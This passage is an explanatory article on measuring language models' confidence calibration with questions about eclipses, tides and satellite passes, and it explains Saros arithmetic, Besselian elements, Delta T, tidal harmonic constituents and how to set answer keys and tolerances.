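# Testing Language Models' Factual Calibration with Eclipses, Tides and Satellite Passes

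## What the test measures and why it uses predictable events

Language models are computer programs that have learned from a large amount of text how to continue text, and many people now use them to look up facts. In a calibration test, a model answers many factual questions and gives its confidence in each answer. The tester then compares those confidences with how often the answers are right. The questions can be about trivia, science or future news. They can also be about computable events, which are dated events, such as eclipses, high tides and satellite passes, whose time or size anyone with the right data can calculate in advance to a known accuracy.

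A model asked when the tide will next be high at Barry, on the Welsh side of the Bristol Channel, can reach an answer in three ways. It can *recall* an answer stored from training text, such as a line from a published tide table for Barry. It can *calculate* the answer from physical rules or known periods, in written reasoning or in code. For example, where there are two high tides a day, they are 12.42 hours apart on average, so a model that has the time of this morning's high tide, 06:10, can add 12 hours 25 minutes and answer 18:35. If it can do neither, it can *guess* by giving a time that merely looks plausible for a high tide.

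The next high water must arrive within about twelve and a half hours, so if the tester accepts any answer within half an hour of the truth, a random guess is right about 8% of the time (60 minutes out of 745). Such a guess is honest if the model states its confidence as 8%. But a reader can't tell from "18:35" alone how the model arrived at it.

Tangermann's *Two People Almost Drown After Asking ChatGPT When Low Tide Was* retells a local news report about two swimmers who went out to Sully Island, near Barry. ChatGPT had told them that low tide was at 9:30 am, and one of them said that conditions on the way back were completely different. The reported answer doesn't show whether ChatGPT reproduced a line from the wrong tide table, made an arithmetic error or invented the time. A stated confidence of 10% might have prompted the swimmers to check a printed tide table, but it would have been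 informative only if ChatGPT's confidence was well calibrated.

### Calibration and discrimination

The test measures *calibration*, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. Suppose a model answers ten tide questions. It states 80% confidence on five of them and gets four right, then states 40% confidence on the other five and gets two right. Its confidence matches its accuracy in both groups, so it is perfectly calibrated on these ten answers, even though it got four wrong.

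*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The model just described has some, because its 80% answers were right more often than its 40% answers. If it had stated 60% on all ten questions and got the same six right, it would still be perfectly calibrated, but it would have no discrimination, and a reader couldn't tell which answers to trust. If it instead stated 90% on each of the six right answers and 80% on each of the four wrong ones, it would separate them perfectly but be poorly calibrated, averaging 86% confidence with only 60% of its answers right. A user who had learned to ignore answers below 85% would be left with only the right ones, but taking the percentages at face value would lead a user to trust the model too much.

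So calibration alone is a weak requirement. For *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) wrote simulated case files, including credit memos about companies that might default on their debts, and asked models for probabilities. They point out that a model can be calibrated by reporting the overall default rate for every company, without using anything in the memos. Similarly, a model that guessed the answer to every tide question and always stated 8% confidence would be calibrated if 8% of its guesses were right.

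Real models often fail in a cruder way. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes an experiment in which a 2025 version of Google's Gemini had to identify 20 sketches. It predicted that it would get about 10 right, but on average it got fewer than one right. Afterwards, it estimated that it had got 14.4 right.

Twenty sketches are enough to show a gap that wide, but detecting smaller gaps takes many more questions. If a perfectly calibrated model gives five answers with 80% confidence, it will get three or fewer right about a quarter of the time by chance. This is one reason to use a source of questions that does not run out.

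### Uncertainty in the world and in the model

A model's stated confidence can be below 100% because of chance in the world or ignorance in the model. Chance in the world is called *aleatoric* uncertainty. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a fair coin, where no amount of further training or context would let a model do better than 50% on the next flip. The model's ignorance is called *epistemic* uncertainty, which more data or better reasoning could reduce.

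Suppose a candidate in an election has a 70% chance of winning. The best possible forecaster would predict that she wins and be wrong 30% of the time. Statisticians call this unavoidable error rate the Bayes error. A model that gives her a 90% chance is overconfident by 20 points, but neither a win nor a loss would prove this. As Dai and colleagues point out, each real case supplies only one observed outcome, which does not reveal the probability behind it. Testers have to pool many forecasts and compare averages, and even then they cannot tell how much of the error any forecaster could have avoided.

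Dai and colleagues avoid this problem by inventing worlds in which they set the probabilities, so that a given credit memo has a default probability of exactly 12.3%. Using computable events also avoids it, because their outcomes involve almost no chance. The true probability that next year's eclipse will have begun by 14:10 at a given place is, for practical purposes, 0 or 1. The Bayes error is therefore close to zero, and nearly all the uncertainty in an answer comes from the model.

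Because these events are predictable, a wrong answer points to an error by the model. If a model assigns a 95% probability to an eclipse starting at 14:10 and it starts at 15:02, the model lacked a fact or made a mistake in the calculation, and its confidence did not reflect the problem. One such miss does not establish bad calibration, because a well-calibrated model is wrong on one in twenty of its 95% answers. But repeated misses cannot be blamed on unexpected events, as they could be in an election forecast after a late swing or surprise turnout.

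Even when an event is predictable, careless wording can make the answer uncertain. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025), which studies whether a model has the knowledge to answer a given question, treats chance as negligible in well-curated factual questions but notes that some ambiguity of language always remains. In a tide question, the time could be local or Greenwich time, and "high tide" could mean the predicted tide or the observed one. The second ambiguity matters because the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which issues the official American predictions, predicts only the astronomical tide, the part that the Moon and Sun cause. Wind and rain also affect the actual tide, and NOAA's *Frequently Asked Questions* name Galveston, Texas, as a port where weather can bring the tide an hour or more early or late. A question about Galveston should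 therefore ask for the predicted tide, because asking for the observed one would make it partly a weather forecast.

### What testers gain, and what it costs them

The most obvious advantage of predictable events is that a tester can score replies immediately, instead of waiting for the outcome as they would with an election. For a high tide eighteen months away, the tester can compute the answer key (the correct answers, each with its own margin of error) before asking the question.

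Another reason to use predictable events is that there are so many of them. NOAA publishes tide predictions for more than 3,000 places, up to two years ahead. Most coasts have two high tides a day, so this one agency provides about two million high tides a year. Software makes predictions of the other events nearly as easy to get. *Brahe* (2026), a programming library for satellite work, predicts upcoming passes over a ground station in seconds with three lines of code. *Solarsystem* (2026), a small package for sunrise, moonrise and similar events, was checked against DE440, an ephemeris (a computed table of positions of the Sun, Moon and planets) from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The paper does not claim professional precision, but questions graded to the nearest few minutes do not need it.

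Testers can also set the difficulty. They can lengthen the lead time between the question and the event, narrow the margin within which an answer counts as right, or move from a famous place to an obscure one. Naming the year of the next total solar eclipse anywhere on Earth is easy, but naming the year of the next one at a particular small town is much harder. In *The Total Solar Eclipse of 2238 and GPT-5.2 Pro*, the blogger spookywriter describes asking successive models, from 2024 onward, about the town of Lion's Head. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro was the first to find the answer, in January 2026. This is one person's anecdote about one town, and it involved models with tools, but it shows how a change of place can turn a simple lookup into a longer search. The blogger's own plan was to go through NASA's file of eclipses one by one until a path crossed the town.

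The main problem with testing models on predictable events is that the answers may be in their training data. People have published almanacs and eclipse tables far in advance for centuries. NASA's *Five Millennium Canon of Solar Eclipses*, for example, maps all 11,898 solar eclipses between 2000 BCE and 3000 CE. Forecasting tests usually try to prevent recall by asking only about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, the stated end date of its training data. This method is imperfect in general, and it doesn't work for eclipses, because an eclipse in 2090 is after every model's cutoff but has been in published tables for years.

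Contaminated questions, whose answers the model may have seen in training, do limited damage to a test of calibration alone. They mostly make it easier, and the model's confidence can match its accuracy whether it recalls the answers or calculates them. But they can ruin a test of whether the model can calculate. The risk of contamination also depends on the type of event. Tide tables typically appear only a year or two ahead. Satellite passes are safer still, because nobody can predict them accurately far enough ahead for a printed table to be very useful.

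### Eclipses, tides and satellite passes compared

Each kind of event becomes impossible to compute for a different reason. Uncertainty about the Earth's rotation limits eclipse predictions. Astronomers can compute where the Moon's shadow will be in uniform time, but which town lies under it depends on how far the Earth has turned. Espenak's *Accuracy of Eclipse Predictions* explains that the rotation is slowing and also fluctuates over decades in ways that nobody can yet predict. Delta T is the difference between uniform time and time measured by this uneven rotation. EclipseWise, an eclipse reference site, gives a formula for the likely error in future values of Delta T. For the 2238 eclipse at Lion's Head, the formula gives about 190 seconds, or 0.8 degrees of longitude. At 45 degrees north that is about 60 kilometres, enough to put a town near the edge of the track outside it, so the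 "correct" answer to the blogger's question also has a margin of error.

Predicting the tide at a place requires past measurements of the water level there. Forecasters use these measurements to calculate the harmonic constituents, the regular waves whose sum gives the tide. The constituents can go out of date when dredging or silting changes the harbour.

Satellite predictions quickly lose accuracy as the orbital data behind them ages. The standard public record of an orbit at one moment is a two-line element set (TLE). Jankovic (2026), in *How long can you trust a Starlink TLE?*, measured this loss of accuracy for 501 of SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites in April 2026, using later public records of the same satellites as the truth. Those later records are themselves uncertain by about a kilometre. Jankovic also excluded intervals in which a satellite appeared to have changed its orbit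 under power, so the measured errors are mostly for satellites that were not manoeuvring.

| Event | How far ahead | What the tester must know locally | What limits accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar eclipse | Centuries | Latitude, longitude and height of the place | The Earth's uneven rotation. EclipseWise puts the standard error at 612 seconds (2.6° of longitude) by 2500 and 1,885 seconds (7.9°) by 3000 |
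| High or low tide | Up to two years in NOAA's public service, longer at well-measured ports | Results of past water-level measurements at that place | Weather, if the question concerns the observed tide; changes to the harbour |
| Satellite pass | Days | The observer's position, plus a fresh two-line element set | Air drag and manoeuvres. Jankovic found a median error of about 1 km after 6 hours and 38 km after 7 days |

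A Starlink satellite travels 38 kilometres in about five seconds, so a week-old record is typically still accurate enough for a question graded to the nearest minute, as long as the satellite has not manoeuvred since.

### What researchers have tested so far

No published benchmark appears to combine questions about dated natural events, answers computed in advance and scoring of the model's stated confidence. Researchers have tested these parts separately.

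The closest design is a test of calendar conversion, *SPAN* (Miao, Fu and Wei, 2025). It pairs question templates with code templates. The tester picks a date, a program fills it into both, and running the code produces the correct answer. A typical question gives today's date in one calendar, such as the Hebrew, and asks for the Gregorian date some number of days later. *SPAN* uses this method partly because fixed public answer lists may end up in training data, the same problem that almanacs pose. Six models, all now well out of date, averaged 34.5% accuracy over dates from 1960 to 2060 and did worse on future dates. But calendars follow rules that people wrote down, and *SPAN* scored only accuracy, without asking the models how sure they were.

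APBench, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025 and cited by *Taramandal-GPT* (2026), tests models on fundamental problems in astrodynamics, the study of how spacecraft move. *AstroMind* (2026) tests reasoning about what a spacecraft is doing and why. It states that no earlier benchmark covers orbital mechanics, but APBench does. Inferring a spacecraft's purpose is very different from predicting the minute it will rise over a given town.

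*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2025) examined models' accuracy and calibration on real political, social and economic events from after the models' cutoffs. Forecasting ability varied sharply with the subject and the framing of the question. A model's calibration on election questions is therefore a poor guide to its calibration on eclipses, which has to be measured directly.

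## Preparing eclipse questions and their correct answers

A solar eclipse happens when the Moon passes between the Sun and the Earth, which is possible only at new moon. A lunar eclipse happens when the Moon passes through the Earth's shadow, which is possible only at full moon. Most new and full moons don't produce an eclipse, because the Moon's orbit is tilted about 5.1 degrees from the plane of the Earth's orbit and the Moon usually passes above or below the line through the Sun and the Earth. The Moon crosses that plane at two points, called *nodes*, and an eclipse needs a new or full moon close to one of them.

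According to Espenak's *Eclipses and the Moon's Orbit*, the Sun takes 173.3 days on average to move from one node to the other, so eclipses come in seasons slightly less than half a year apart. NASA's *Eclipses During 2026* lists a solar eclipse on 17 February and a lunar one on 3 March, then a solar eclipse on 12 August and a lunar one on 28 August. This pattern rules out many wrong dates, such as 2 August 2025, the date given in a widely shared but false eclipse claim. That date was also more than a week after new moon.

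### Calculating an eclipse from an earlier one

The easiest way to calculate a future eclipse is to start from a past one and add a *Saros*, a period of about 18 years, 11 days and 8 hours. This works because three lunar cycles each fit into a Saros an almost whole number of times. The mean cycle lengths below come from Espenak's *Eclipses and the Saros*.

| Lunar cycle | Mean length (days) | Number in a Saros | Total (days) |
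|---|---|---|---|
| New moon to new moon | 29.530589 | 223 | 6,585.32 |
| Node back to the same node | 27.212221 | 242 | 6,585.36 |
| Closest point to Earth back to closest point | 27.554550 | 239 | 6,585.54 |

After one Saros the Moon is therefore new again, close to the same node, and at nearly the same distance from the Earth. This distance determines whether the Moon looks large enough to cover the whole Sun.

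The Saros is 7 hours and 43 minutes longer than a whole number of days. In that extra time the Earth turns 116 degrees, usually rounded to 120, so the eclipse one Saros later falls about a third of the way round the world to the west. An eclipse returns to roughly the same region only after three Saroses, or 54 years and about a month.

For the total solar eclipse of 12 August 2026, Espenak's *Path of the Total Solar Eclipse of 2026 Aug 12* puts greatest eclipse at 17:45:54 Universal Time (UT), the time scale that follows the Earth's rotation and that many people know as Greenwich Mean Time. Greatest eclipse is the moment when the axis of the Moon's shadow passes closest to the Earth's centre. There are 6,575 days from 12 August 2026 to 12 August 2044, including five leap days. Adding ten days gives 22 August, and adding another 7 hours 43 minutes crosses midnight and gives 01:28:54 UT on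 23 August 2044.

The date is right, but the time is 13 minutes 20 seconds late. Espenak's *Path of the Total Solar Eclipse of 2044 Aug 23* gives 01:15:34 UT. The Earth's uneven rotation explains only 16 seconds of the gap. The rest comes from using the average length of a month. The time from one new moon to the next can differ from that average by about seven hours, and most but not all of this variation cancels over 223 months. NASA's *Saros Series Catalog of Solar Eclipses* lists all 72 eclipses in the series that includes these two. The interval between consecutive eclipses in the series exceeds 6,585 days by between 6 hours 24 minutes and 8 hours 52 minutes.

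Someone who knows the times of recent eclipses in the series can predict the next one much more accurately. The excess was 7 hours 19 minutes 5 seconds between the eclipses of 1990 and 2008, and 5 minutes 49 seconds longer between those of 2008 and 2026. Assuming the same increase again gives a time for 2044 that is only 47 seconds late. Accepting any answer within half an hour therefore tests whether a model can add an average Saros. To get within one minute, the model needs better data or a full computation.

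The Saros predicts the place of an eclipse less reliably. The point of greatest eclipse in 2026 was at 25.2° west, so the 120-degree rule predicts 145° west for 2044. The catalogue gives 120.4° west, about 1,200 kilometres away, and the path of totality there is only 453 kilometres wide. The rule fails partly because the shadow strikes the Earth at a more glancing angle in 2044 and lands at a different point relative to the Sun. Lines of longitude lie close together this far north, so such a shift changes the longitude a lot.

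The type of eclipse can change too. The eclipse on 3 September 2062, one Saros after the 2044 eclipse, will be only partial because the shadow's axis will miss the Earth. A model that adds two Saroses to the 2026 date and predicts a total eclipse will get the type wrong, even though its date is correct.

### Why the local date can differ

An answer key copied from an eclipse catalogue can give the wrong local date. The catalogue date of the 2044 total eclipse is 23 August, but under present time zones it will still be 22 August everywhere on land in the path of totality. The Moon's full shadow first touches the ground in north-west Greenland at about 00:47 UT. It reaches the Montana border at about 01:42 UT, which is 7:42 in the evening of 22 August in Montana's present summer time, six hours behind UT.

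News reports therefore give different dates. KTVH's *When is the next total solar eclipse in Montana*, from a television station in Helena, gives 22 August. KXLF's *How much of the solar eclipse will be visible in Montana*, from another Montana station, and CBS News' *When is the next total solar eclipse in the U.S.?* both give 23 August, which CBS attributes to NASA. NationalEclipse.com's *2044 Eclipse Maps* gives 23 August for the eclipse as a whole and 22 August for the United States.

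If a question asks for the date in Montana but the answer key lists the UT date, 23 August, a model that correctly answers 22 August with 95% confidence will be marked wrong and look overconfident. Asking for the date in UT helps, but it isn't enough if the question asks when the eclipse "begins", because the partial phase starts somewhere on Earth at 23:09 UT on 22 August, according to moonblink.info.

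The date of a lunar eclipse can also depend on the time zone. The eclipse of 28 August 2026 peaked at 04:13 UT, which was 00:13 on 28 August in New York but 21:13 on 27 August in Los Angeles.

Scoring software can also make errors around midnight. In the tests of *Solarsystem*, two predictions of the same moonrise could fall on either side of midnight and appear to differ by almost 24 hours. A scorer should therefore compare full dates and times, not clock times alone.

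### From an ephemeris to the time at a place

To get exact answers, a tester starts with the positions of the Sun and Moon from an ephemeris. A program turns these positions into *Besselian elements*, a small set of numbers describing the Moon's shadow. The German astronomer Friedrich Bessel developed the method in the 1820s. He imagined a flat plane through the Earth's centre, at right angles to the shadow's axis. On that plane the outline of the shadow is always a circle, which makes it easy to describe:

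- *x* and *y* give the position of the shadow's axis on the plane, in Earth radii.
- *l*₁ and *l*₂ give the radii of the outer shadow, where the eclipse is partial, and the inner shadow, where it is total.
- *d* and *μ* give the direction of the axis relative to the turning Earth.
- tan *f*₁ and tan *f*₂ give the slopes of the two shadow cones, whose width changes with distance from the Moon.

The first six numbers change during the eclipse, and a short polynomial describes each of them:

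a = a₀ + a₁t + a₂t² + a₃t³

Here *t* is the number of hours since a reference time. In Espenak's *Besselian Elements for the Total Solar Eclipse of 2024 Apr 08*, the reference time is 18:00 Terrestrial Dynamical Time (TD), a uniform time scale that ignores the Earth's rotation. Leaving out the tiny higher terms, the position of the axis is:

x = −0.318157 + 0.5117105t

y = 0.219747 + 0.2709586t

The distance from the Earth's centre to the shadow's axis is √(x² + y²), which is smallest when *t* is 0.308 hours. That gives greatest eclipse at 18:18:29 TD, the same second as in Espenak's table. The distance is then 0.343 Earth radii, so the axis strikes the Earth.

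The last step is to find the times at a particular place. The program converts the observer's latitude, longitude and height into coordinates on the same plane, *ξ* and *η*, plus a distance *ζ* above it. It then compares two quantities:

m = √((x − ξ)² + (y − η)²)

L = l − ζ tan f

The first quantity, *m*, is the observer's distance from the shadow's axis, and the second is the shadow's radius at the observer's level. The partial eclipse begins when *m* shrinks to the radius of the outer shadow, and totality begins when it shrinks to the radius of the inner one. In the usual convention the inner radius is negative for a total eclipse, so the program ignores its sign. Because the observer moves as the Earth turns, the program tries a time and corrects it repeatedly until it stops changing significantly. A model with access to code can carry out all these steps itself, and one has written its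 own eclipse finder.

The result depends heavily on the place. For León, Spain, NASA's *August 12, 2026* lists totality from 8:28 to 8:30 pm local time. Totality began there at 18:28 UT, 42 minutes after greatest eclipse, so "What time was the eclipse?" has no single answer.

### How accurate the answer key is

Even a carefully computed key has several sources of error.

| Source of error | Approximate size |
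|---|---|
| Positions of the Sun and Moon | Under 1 second, judging from published times for 2026 |
| Future Delta T | Standard error of 12 seconds for 2044 and 52 seconds for 2105 |
| Mountains and valleys at the Moon's edge | 1–3 seconds in the length of totality; 1–3 km at the edge of the path |
| The Sun's radius | Up to 600 metres at the edge of the path |

The calculated positions of the Sun and Moon account for very little of the disagreement between sources about eclipse times. NASA's catalogue puts greatest eclipse on 12 August 2026 at 17:47:06 TD, and *Total Solar Eclipse of 2026 Aug 12* (Espenak, 2016) gives 17:47:05.8. Converting to UT introduces more disagreement, because it requires subtracting Delta T, and sources use values of 71.4, 72.5 and 75.4 seconds for this eclipse. Some web pages skip the conversion and label 17:47:06 as civil time, which makes it more than a minute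 late.

Friction from the tides lengthens the day by about 2.3 milliseconds per century, as Espenak explains in *Eclipse Predictions and Earth's Rotation*, while changes in the ice caps and the Earth's molten core make the slowing uneven. These tiny changes add up in Delta T. The formula on EclipseWise for the standard error of a future value, which P. J. Huber devised, gives the result in seconds:

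σ = 365.25 × N × √[(N × Q / 3) × (1 + N / M)] / 1000

*N* is the number of years after 2005, the calibration year. *M* is 2,500, the length in years of the historical record, and *Q* is 0.058, a measure of how much the length of the day wanders. For 2105, *N* is 100 and the part under the square root is 1.933 × 1.04, or 2.011. Its root is 1.418, and multiplying that by 36.525 gives an error of about 52 seconds. In that time the Earth turns 0.22 degrees, which moves the path by about 24 kilometres at the equator and 17 kilometres at 45 degrees north. For 2126, a century from now, the error is about 69 seconds.

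For the eclipse of 8 April 2024, Espenak's page of Besselian elements, dated February 2014, assumed a Delta T of 70.6 seconds. The measured value was about 69.2 seconds, so the prediction was 1.4 seconds too high. That error moves the predicted shadow by about half a kilometre at the latitude of Texas. *Polynomial Expressions for Delta T (ΔT)*, by Espenak and Meeus, gives an older formula extrapolated from data up to 2005. It predicts 74.0 seconds for April 2024, which is 4.8 seconds too high. Huber's formula gives a standard error of 4.2 seconds for 2024, so an error of this size is unsurprising.

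Both predictions were too high because the forecasters expected Delta T to keep growing, and it has barely changed since 2017. NASA's published time for the 2044 eclipse may be wrong for the same reason. It is based on a Delta T of 87.5 seconds, and if the value stays near 69 seconds, greatest eclipse will come about 18 seconds later in UT than the time in NASA's table.

Ordinary clocks follow Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which timekeepers have held within 0.9 seconds of UT by adding leap seconds. On 15 October 2026 the General Conference on Weights and Measures, which sets the rules for international timekeeping, voted to allow a gap of up to an hour from May 2027. If timekeepers add no more leap seconds, UTC will stay 69.2 seconds behind TD, and the clock time of greatest eclipse will no longer depend on the Earth's rotation, although the place where the shadow falls still will. Espenak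 and Meeus's formulas put Delta T at about 215 seconds in 2105, so the correct answers in UT and UTC could by then differ by almost two and a half minutes.

### The dispute over the size of the Sun

The Sun's size affects where totality ends. Most eclipse calculations have used a solar radius of 959.63 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree) as seen from the Earth, a value that the astronomer Arthur Auwers published in 1891. *Most solar eclipse maps have a major flaw* (Carter, 2025) reports that Luca Quaglia, who computes eclipse paths, and his colleagues put the radius higher, at 959.95 arcseconds, plus or minus 0.05.

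A larger Sun is harder to cover, so the path of totality becomes narrower. Multiplying the difference of 0.32 arcseconds by the Moon's distance of about 360,000 kilometres gives roughly 560 metres on each side. This agrees with Carter's figure of up to 600 metres.

Quaglia's team measures the Sun's radius from the edge of the eclipse path, where a small change in the Sun's size has the greatest effect. For the 2024 eclipse they chose Stephenville, Texas, just outside the edge calculated from other radius values. They film the spectrum of the last and first points of sunlight shining through valleys on the Moon, and time each frame by GPS. They can then work out which radius fits the moments when those points vanished and reappeared.

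The method tests the radius directly, but the experts Carter quotes all favour the new value. The Sun's bright disc fades gradually into the layers above, so part of the dispute is about where to set its boundary. Quaglia's maps show a "zone of uncertainty" at the edge instead of a single line.

None of this matters much near the middle of the path. In 2024, totality at the point of greatest eclipse lasted 268 seconds, and the path there was 197.5 kilometres wide. If the shadow were a circle, a place one kilometre inside the edge would get about 38 seconds of totality. Moving the edge inwards by 600 metres would cut that to about 24 seconds, and a place half a kilometre inside the original edge would get none.

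### Rules for a sound question

Every question should name the time scale and the exact event, such as greatest eclipse or the start of totality. UT suits questions about the eclipse as a whole, provided the answer key records the Delta T used to calculate the time. Local time makes sense only for eclipses in the next few years, because a government may change its time zone before an eclipse in, say, 2044.

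For local events, the question should give the latitude, longitude and height. A town's name is often precise enough for timing. The shadow crossed northern Spain in 2026 at about 2.5 kilometres per second, so it took about four seconds to travel 10 kilometres. But a name can be too imprecise for asking whether totality occurs. The edge of the 2026 path ran through the Madrid area, with the northern suburbs inside the path, so the correct answer to "Was the eclipse total in Madrid?" depended on where in the area the observer was.

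Testers should choose places well away from the edge of the eclipse's path. For 2044, 20 kilometres is a reasonable minimum, since it is well above the combined effects of Delta T, the Moon's uneven edge and the Sun's radius. For an eclipse in 2105 at 45 degrees north, three standard errors of Delta T alone could move the path by about 50 kilometres.

The tolerance should be several times the answer key's error. Suppose this error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 seconds, as for 2044, and the tester accepts answers within 12 seconds of the key. A model that gave the eclipse's true time would still be marked wrong about 32% of the time. If the model had stated 99% confidence, the key's error would make it look overconfident. With a tolerance of 36 seconds, the chance of marking the true time wrong falls to about 0.3%.

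A sound question might therefore read: "At what time, in Universal Time, will the total solar eclipse of August 2044 reach greatest eclipse? Give the date, hour, minute and second." The correct answer would be 23 August, 01:15:34 UT, with a tolerance of one minute. A model's answer would pass if it assumed Delta T would stay at 69 seconds, but fail if it simply added an average Saros.

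## Preparing tide questions and their correct answers

To predict an eclipse at a town, an astronomer needs only the town's latitude, longitude and height. To predict the tide at a port, a forecaster also needs a record of the water level there. That record supplies the numbers for a formula that adds up the port's harmonic constituents. NOAA's *What are Harmonic Constituents?* gives the formula as:

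h = H₀ + Σ f H cos[at + (V₀ + u) − κ]

The Σ stands for a sum. The forecaster works out everything after it for each constituent and adds the results.

- *h* is the height of the tide at time *t*, in hours from a chosen start such as the beginning of the year.
- *H*₀ is the average water level above the *datum*, the reference level for heights.
- *H* is the constituent's average amplitude, or how far it lifts the water above the average level.
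- *f* adjusts that amplitude for a slow change in the tilt of the Moon's orbit, which repeats every 18.6 years.
- *a* is the constituent's speed in degrees per hour, where 360 degrees is one full wave.
- *V*₀ + *u* is the point the wave would have reached at *t* = 0 in an imaginary ocean that covers the whole Earth and responds instantly to the Moon and Sun.
- *κ* (kappa) is the delay, in degrees, of the real wave at this port behind the imaginary one.

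NOAA normally uses 37 constituents. It uses 120 at Anchorage, Alaska, where the tide has a more complicated shape, according to *Tide of the Time* (Hart-Davis, Sulzbach and colleagues, 2026), a survey of tide-gauge records from 3,591 sites.

### How two waves make spring and neap tides

The largest constituent at most ports is the main lunar wave, M2. The Moon moves along its orbit while the Earth turns, so a port takes about 24 hours 50 minutes to come back under the Moon. M2 peaks twice in that time, or every 12.42 hours, which is a speed of 28.984 degrees per hour. The main solar wave, S2, peaks exactly every 12 hours, at 30 degrees per hour.

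S2 therefore gains 1.016 degrees on M2 every hour, or one full wave every 14.8 days. When their peaks coincide, the port has *spring tides*, with very high high tides and very low low tides. About a week later, one wave peaks while the other is at its lowest, and the port has *neap tides*, with a much smaller range.

Suppose M2 has an amplitude of 2.0 metres at an invented port, S2 has an amplitude of 0.7 metres, and both peak at *t* = 0. Measuring from the average level and ignoring the small *f* adjustment, the formula becomes:

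h = 2.0 cos(28.984t) + 0.7 cos(30t)

At the start the water is 2.7 metres above average. Three hours later it is only 0.11 metres above, because M2 has fallen almost to zero and S2 has reached zero. The range from low to high tide is about 5.4 metres at spring tides and 2.6 metres at neap tides.

The solar wave also changes the time of high tide. The next table compares the formula with the simple method of adding 12 hours 25 minutes for each high tide.

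| High tide after the start | Time from the formula | Time from the simple method | Error of the simple method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 h 18 min | 12 h 25 min | 7 min late |
| 4th | 49 h 15 min | 49 h 40 min | 25 min late |
| 5th | 61 h 34 min | 62 h 05 min | 31 min late |
| 9th | 111 h 03 min | 111 h 45 min | 42 min late |

The error almost disappears by the fourteenth high tide, around neaps, and after that the simple method gives times that are too early. At this port, with a tolerance of half an hour, the method works for about two days after a spring tide and then fails for several days.

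### Universal periods and local measurements

The speeds in the formula are the same everywhere because they come from the motions of the Earth, Moon and Sun. The amplitudes and delays differ from port to port because they depend on how water moves through the surrounding ocean, bays and channels (Parker, 2007, *Tidal Analysis and Prediction*, a NOAA manual).

One reason is resonance. Water in a basin sloshes with a natural period of 2L/√(gD), where *L* is the basin's length, *D* its depth and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. If that period is close to the tide's, the tide grows. Without friction, a basin 495 kilometres long and 50 metres deep has a natural period of 12.4 hours, almost exactly that of M2. If the basin were 40 metres deep, its period would be 13.9 hours and it would amplify the tide much less.

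Knowing the latitude, or even the tide at a nearby port, is not enough to predict a place's tides. Cook Inlet in Alaska has tidal ranges above 30 feet, while NOAA gives ranges of 5 to 7 feet for places at the same latitude on the Bering Sea. High tide takes about five hours to travel from the mouth of the Strait of Juan de Fuca, between the United States and Canada, to the far end of the connected Strait of Georgia.

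Spring tides, the largest tides, usually come some time after the new or full moon, but the lag varies by location. Hart-Davis and colleagues put it at about two days in Liverpool and 18 hours in New York, while in Honolulu spring tides come before the new or full moon.

No language model can derive a port's high tide from physics alone. Computer simulations of moving water come closest, but they need measured depths and accurate tide predictions at the edge of the simulated area. Parker judged that they are rarely as accurate as a good analysis of the port's own records. NOAA needs at least 30 days of measurements to work out most of a port's constants (the amplitude and delay of each tidal constituent), and a year to cover all 37 constituents.

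### Three types of tide question

Tidal periods are the same everywhere but the constants are local, so a tester can control how much a model has to know already. Three types of question are useful.

**The question names the port but gives no other information about it.** An example is "What time, in Greenwich Mean Time, does NOAA predict for the first high tide at Boston on 9 March 2028?" A closed-book model, working without search or code, has to remember something about Boston, such as a line from a tide table, the port's constants, or the usual time of high tide at new and full moon. From that last figure, it can estimate the time on any date by adding about 50 minutes for each day since the new or full moon.

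A wrong answer shows that the model either lacked the local information or misused it, but doesn't show which of the two happened. It is also weak evidence of whether the model understands tides. The swimmers stranded at Sully Island had asked ChatGPT a question of this type.

**The tester gives the time of one high tide** and asks for the time of the next, or of one several tides later. The model then doesn't need to know the local delay, only the 12.42-hour period and how to add. A wrong answer for the next tide suggests that the model did not know the period or made an arithmetic mistake, but a wrong answer for a tide four days later may only mean that it ignored the solar wave, as the simple method does in the table above.

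This type of question works only at ports with two similar high tides a day. Parts of the Gulf of Mexico and south-western Australia have mainly one a day, and San Francisco has two of unequal height. Testers can screen ports by their *form factor*, which is the combined amplitude of the two largest once-a-day waves divided by the combined amplitude of M2 and S2. Hart-Davis and colleagues class a port as twice-daily if its form factor is below 0.25.

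The tester could give the two-wave formula above, with all its constants, and ask for the time of the ninth high tide after the start. The correct answer is 111 hours 3 minutes. The model needs no local knowledge, so a wrong answer means that it misapplied the formula or miscalculated. An answer of 111 hours 45 minutes would suggest that it added average intervals instead of using the formula.

Questions with real constants need more care, because forecasters measure the delay *κ* in several ways. Confusing a delay relative to Greenwich with one relative to US Eastern Standard Time shifts M2 by 145 degrees, or five hours. The tester can avoid this by combining (*V*₀ + *u*) − *κ* into a single starting angle for each wave.

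A model that answers the last two types of question correctly and gets the first wrong can calculate tides but lacks data about the port. If it is well calibrated, its confidence should rise as the tester supplies more of the information it needs.

### How often a random guess is right

The chance of guessing a high tide correctly depends on the tolerance. If the tester accepts answers up to *w* minutes early or late, a random time is right with probability 2*w*/745, which is 2.7% for 10 minutes, 8% for 30 minutes and 16.1% for an hour. At a port with one high tide a day, the 30-minute figure is about 4%.

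On 100 questions with a 30-minute tolerance, a model that guesses at random gets about eight right on average, and 14 or more about 3% of the time, so a score of ten is no evidence that the model knows anything about tides.

A question's wording can change these figures. If it asks for "high tide on 9 March" and the tester accepts either of that day's two high tides, a random clock time has an 8.3% chance of being right (120 minutes out of 1,440). If only the earlier tide counts, the chance is 4.2%. The calculation assumes that the model gives a single time, since a wide enough interval would always contain the answer.

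Tahiti is a port to avoid. M2 is unusually weak there, only about as large as S2, and Parker notes that high tide therefore comes at about the same time every day. A model that always gave that time would score far above 8% without calculating anything.

### Choosing the answer key

As in the Galveston example, the correct answer should be the published prediction, because weather and river flow can shift the observed tide. During a storm surge, when wind and low air pressure raise the sea, the tide can travel faster through the deeper water and arrive early. Heavy river flow changes the times of high and low tide at Philadelphia.

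Published predictions also differ in quality. NOAA calculates the tide directly from local constants at its *harmonic stations*. For its *subordinate stations*, which have shorter records, it applies fixed adjustments to the high and low tides at a nearby harmonic station.

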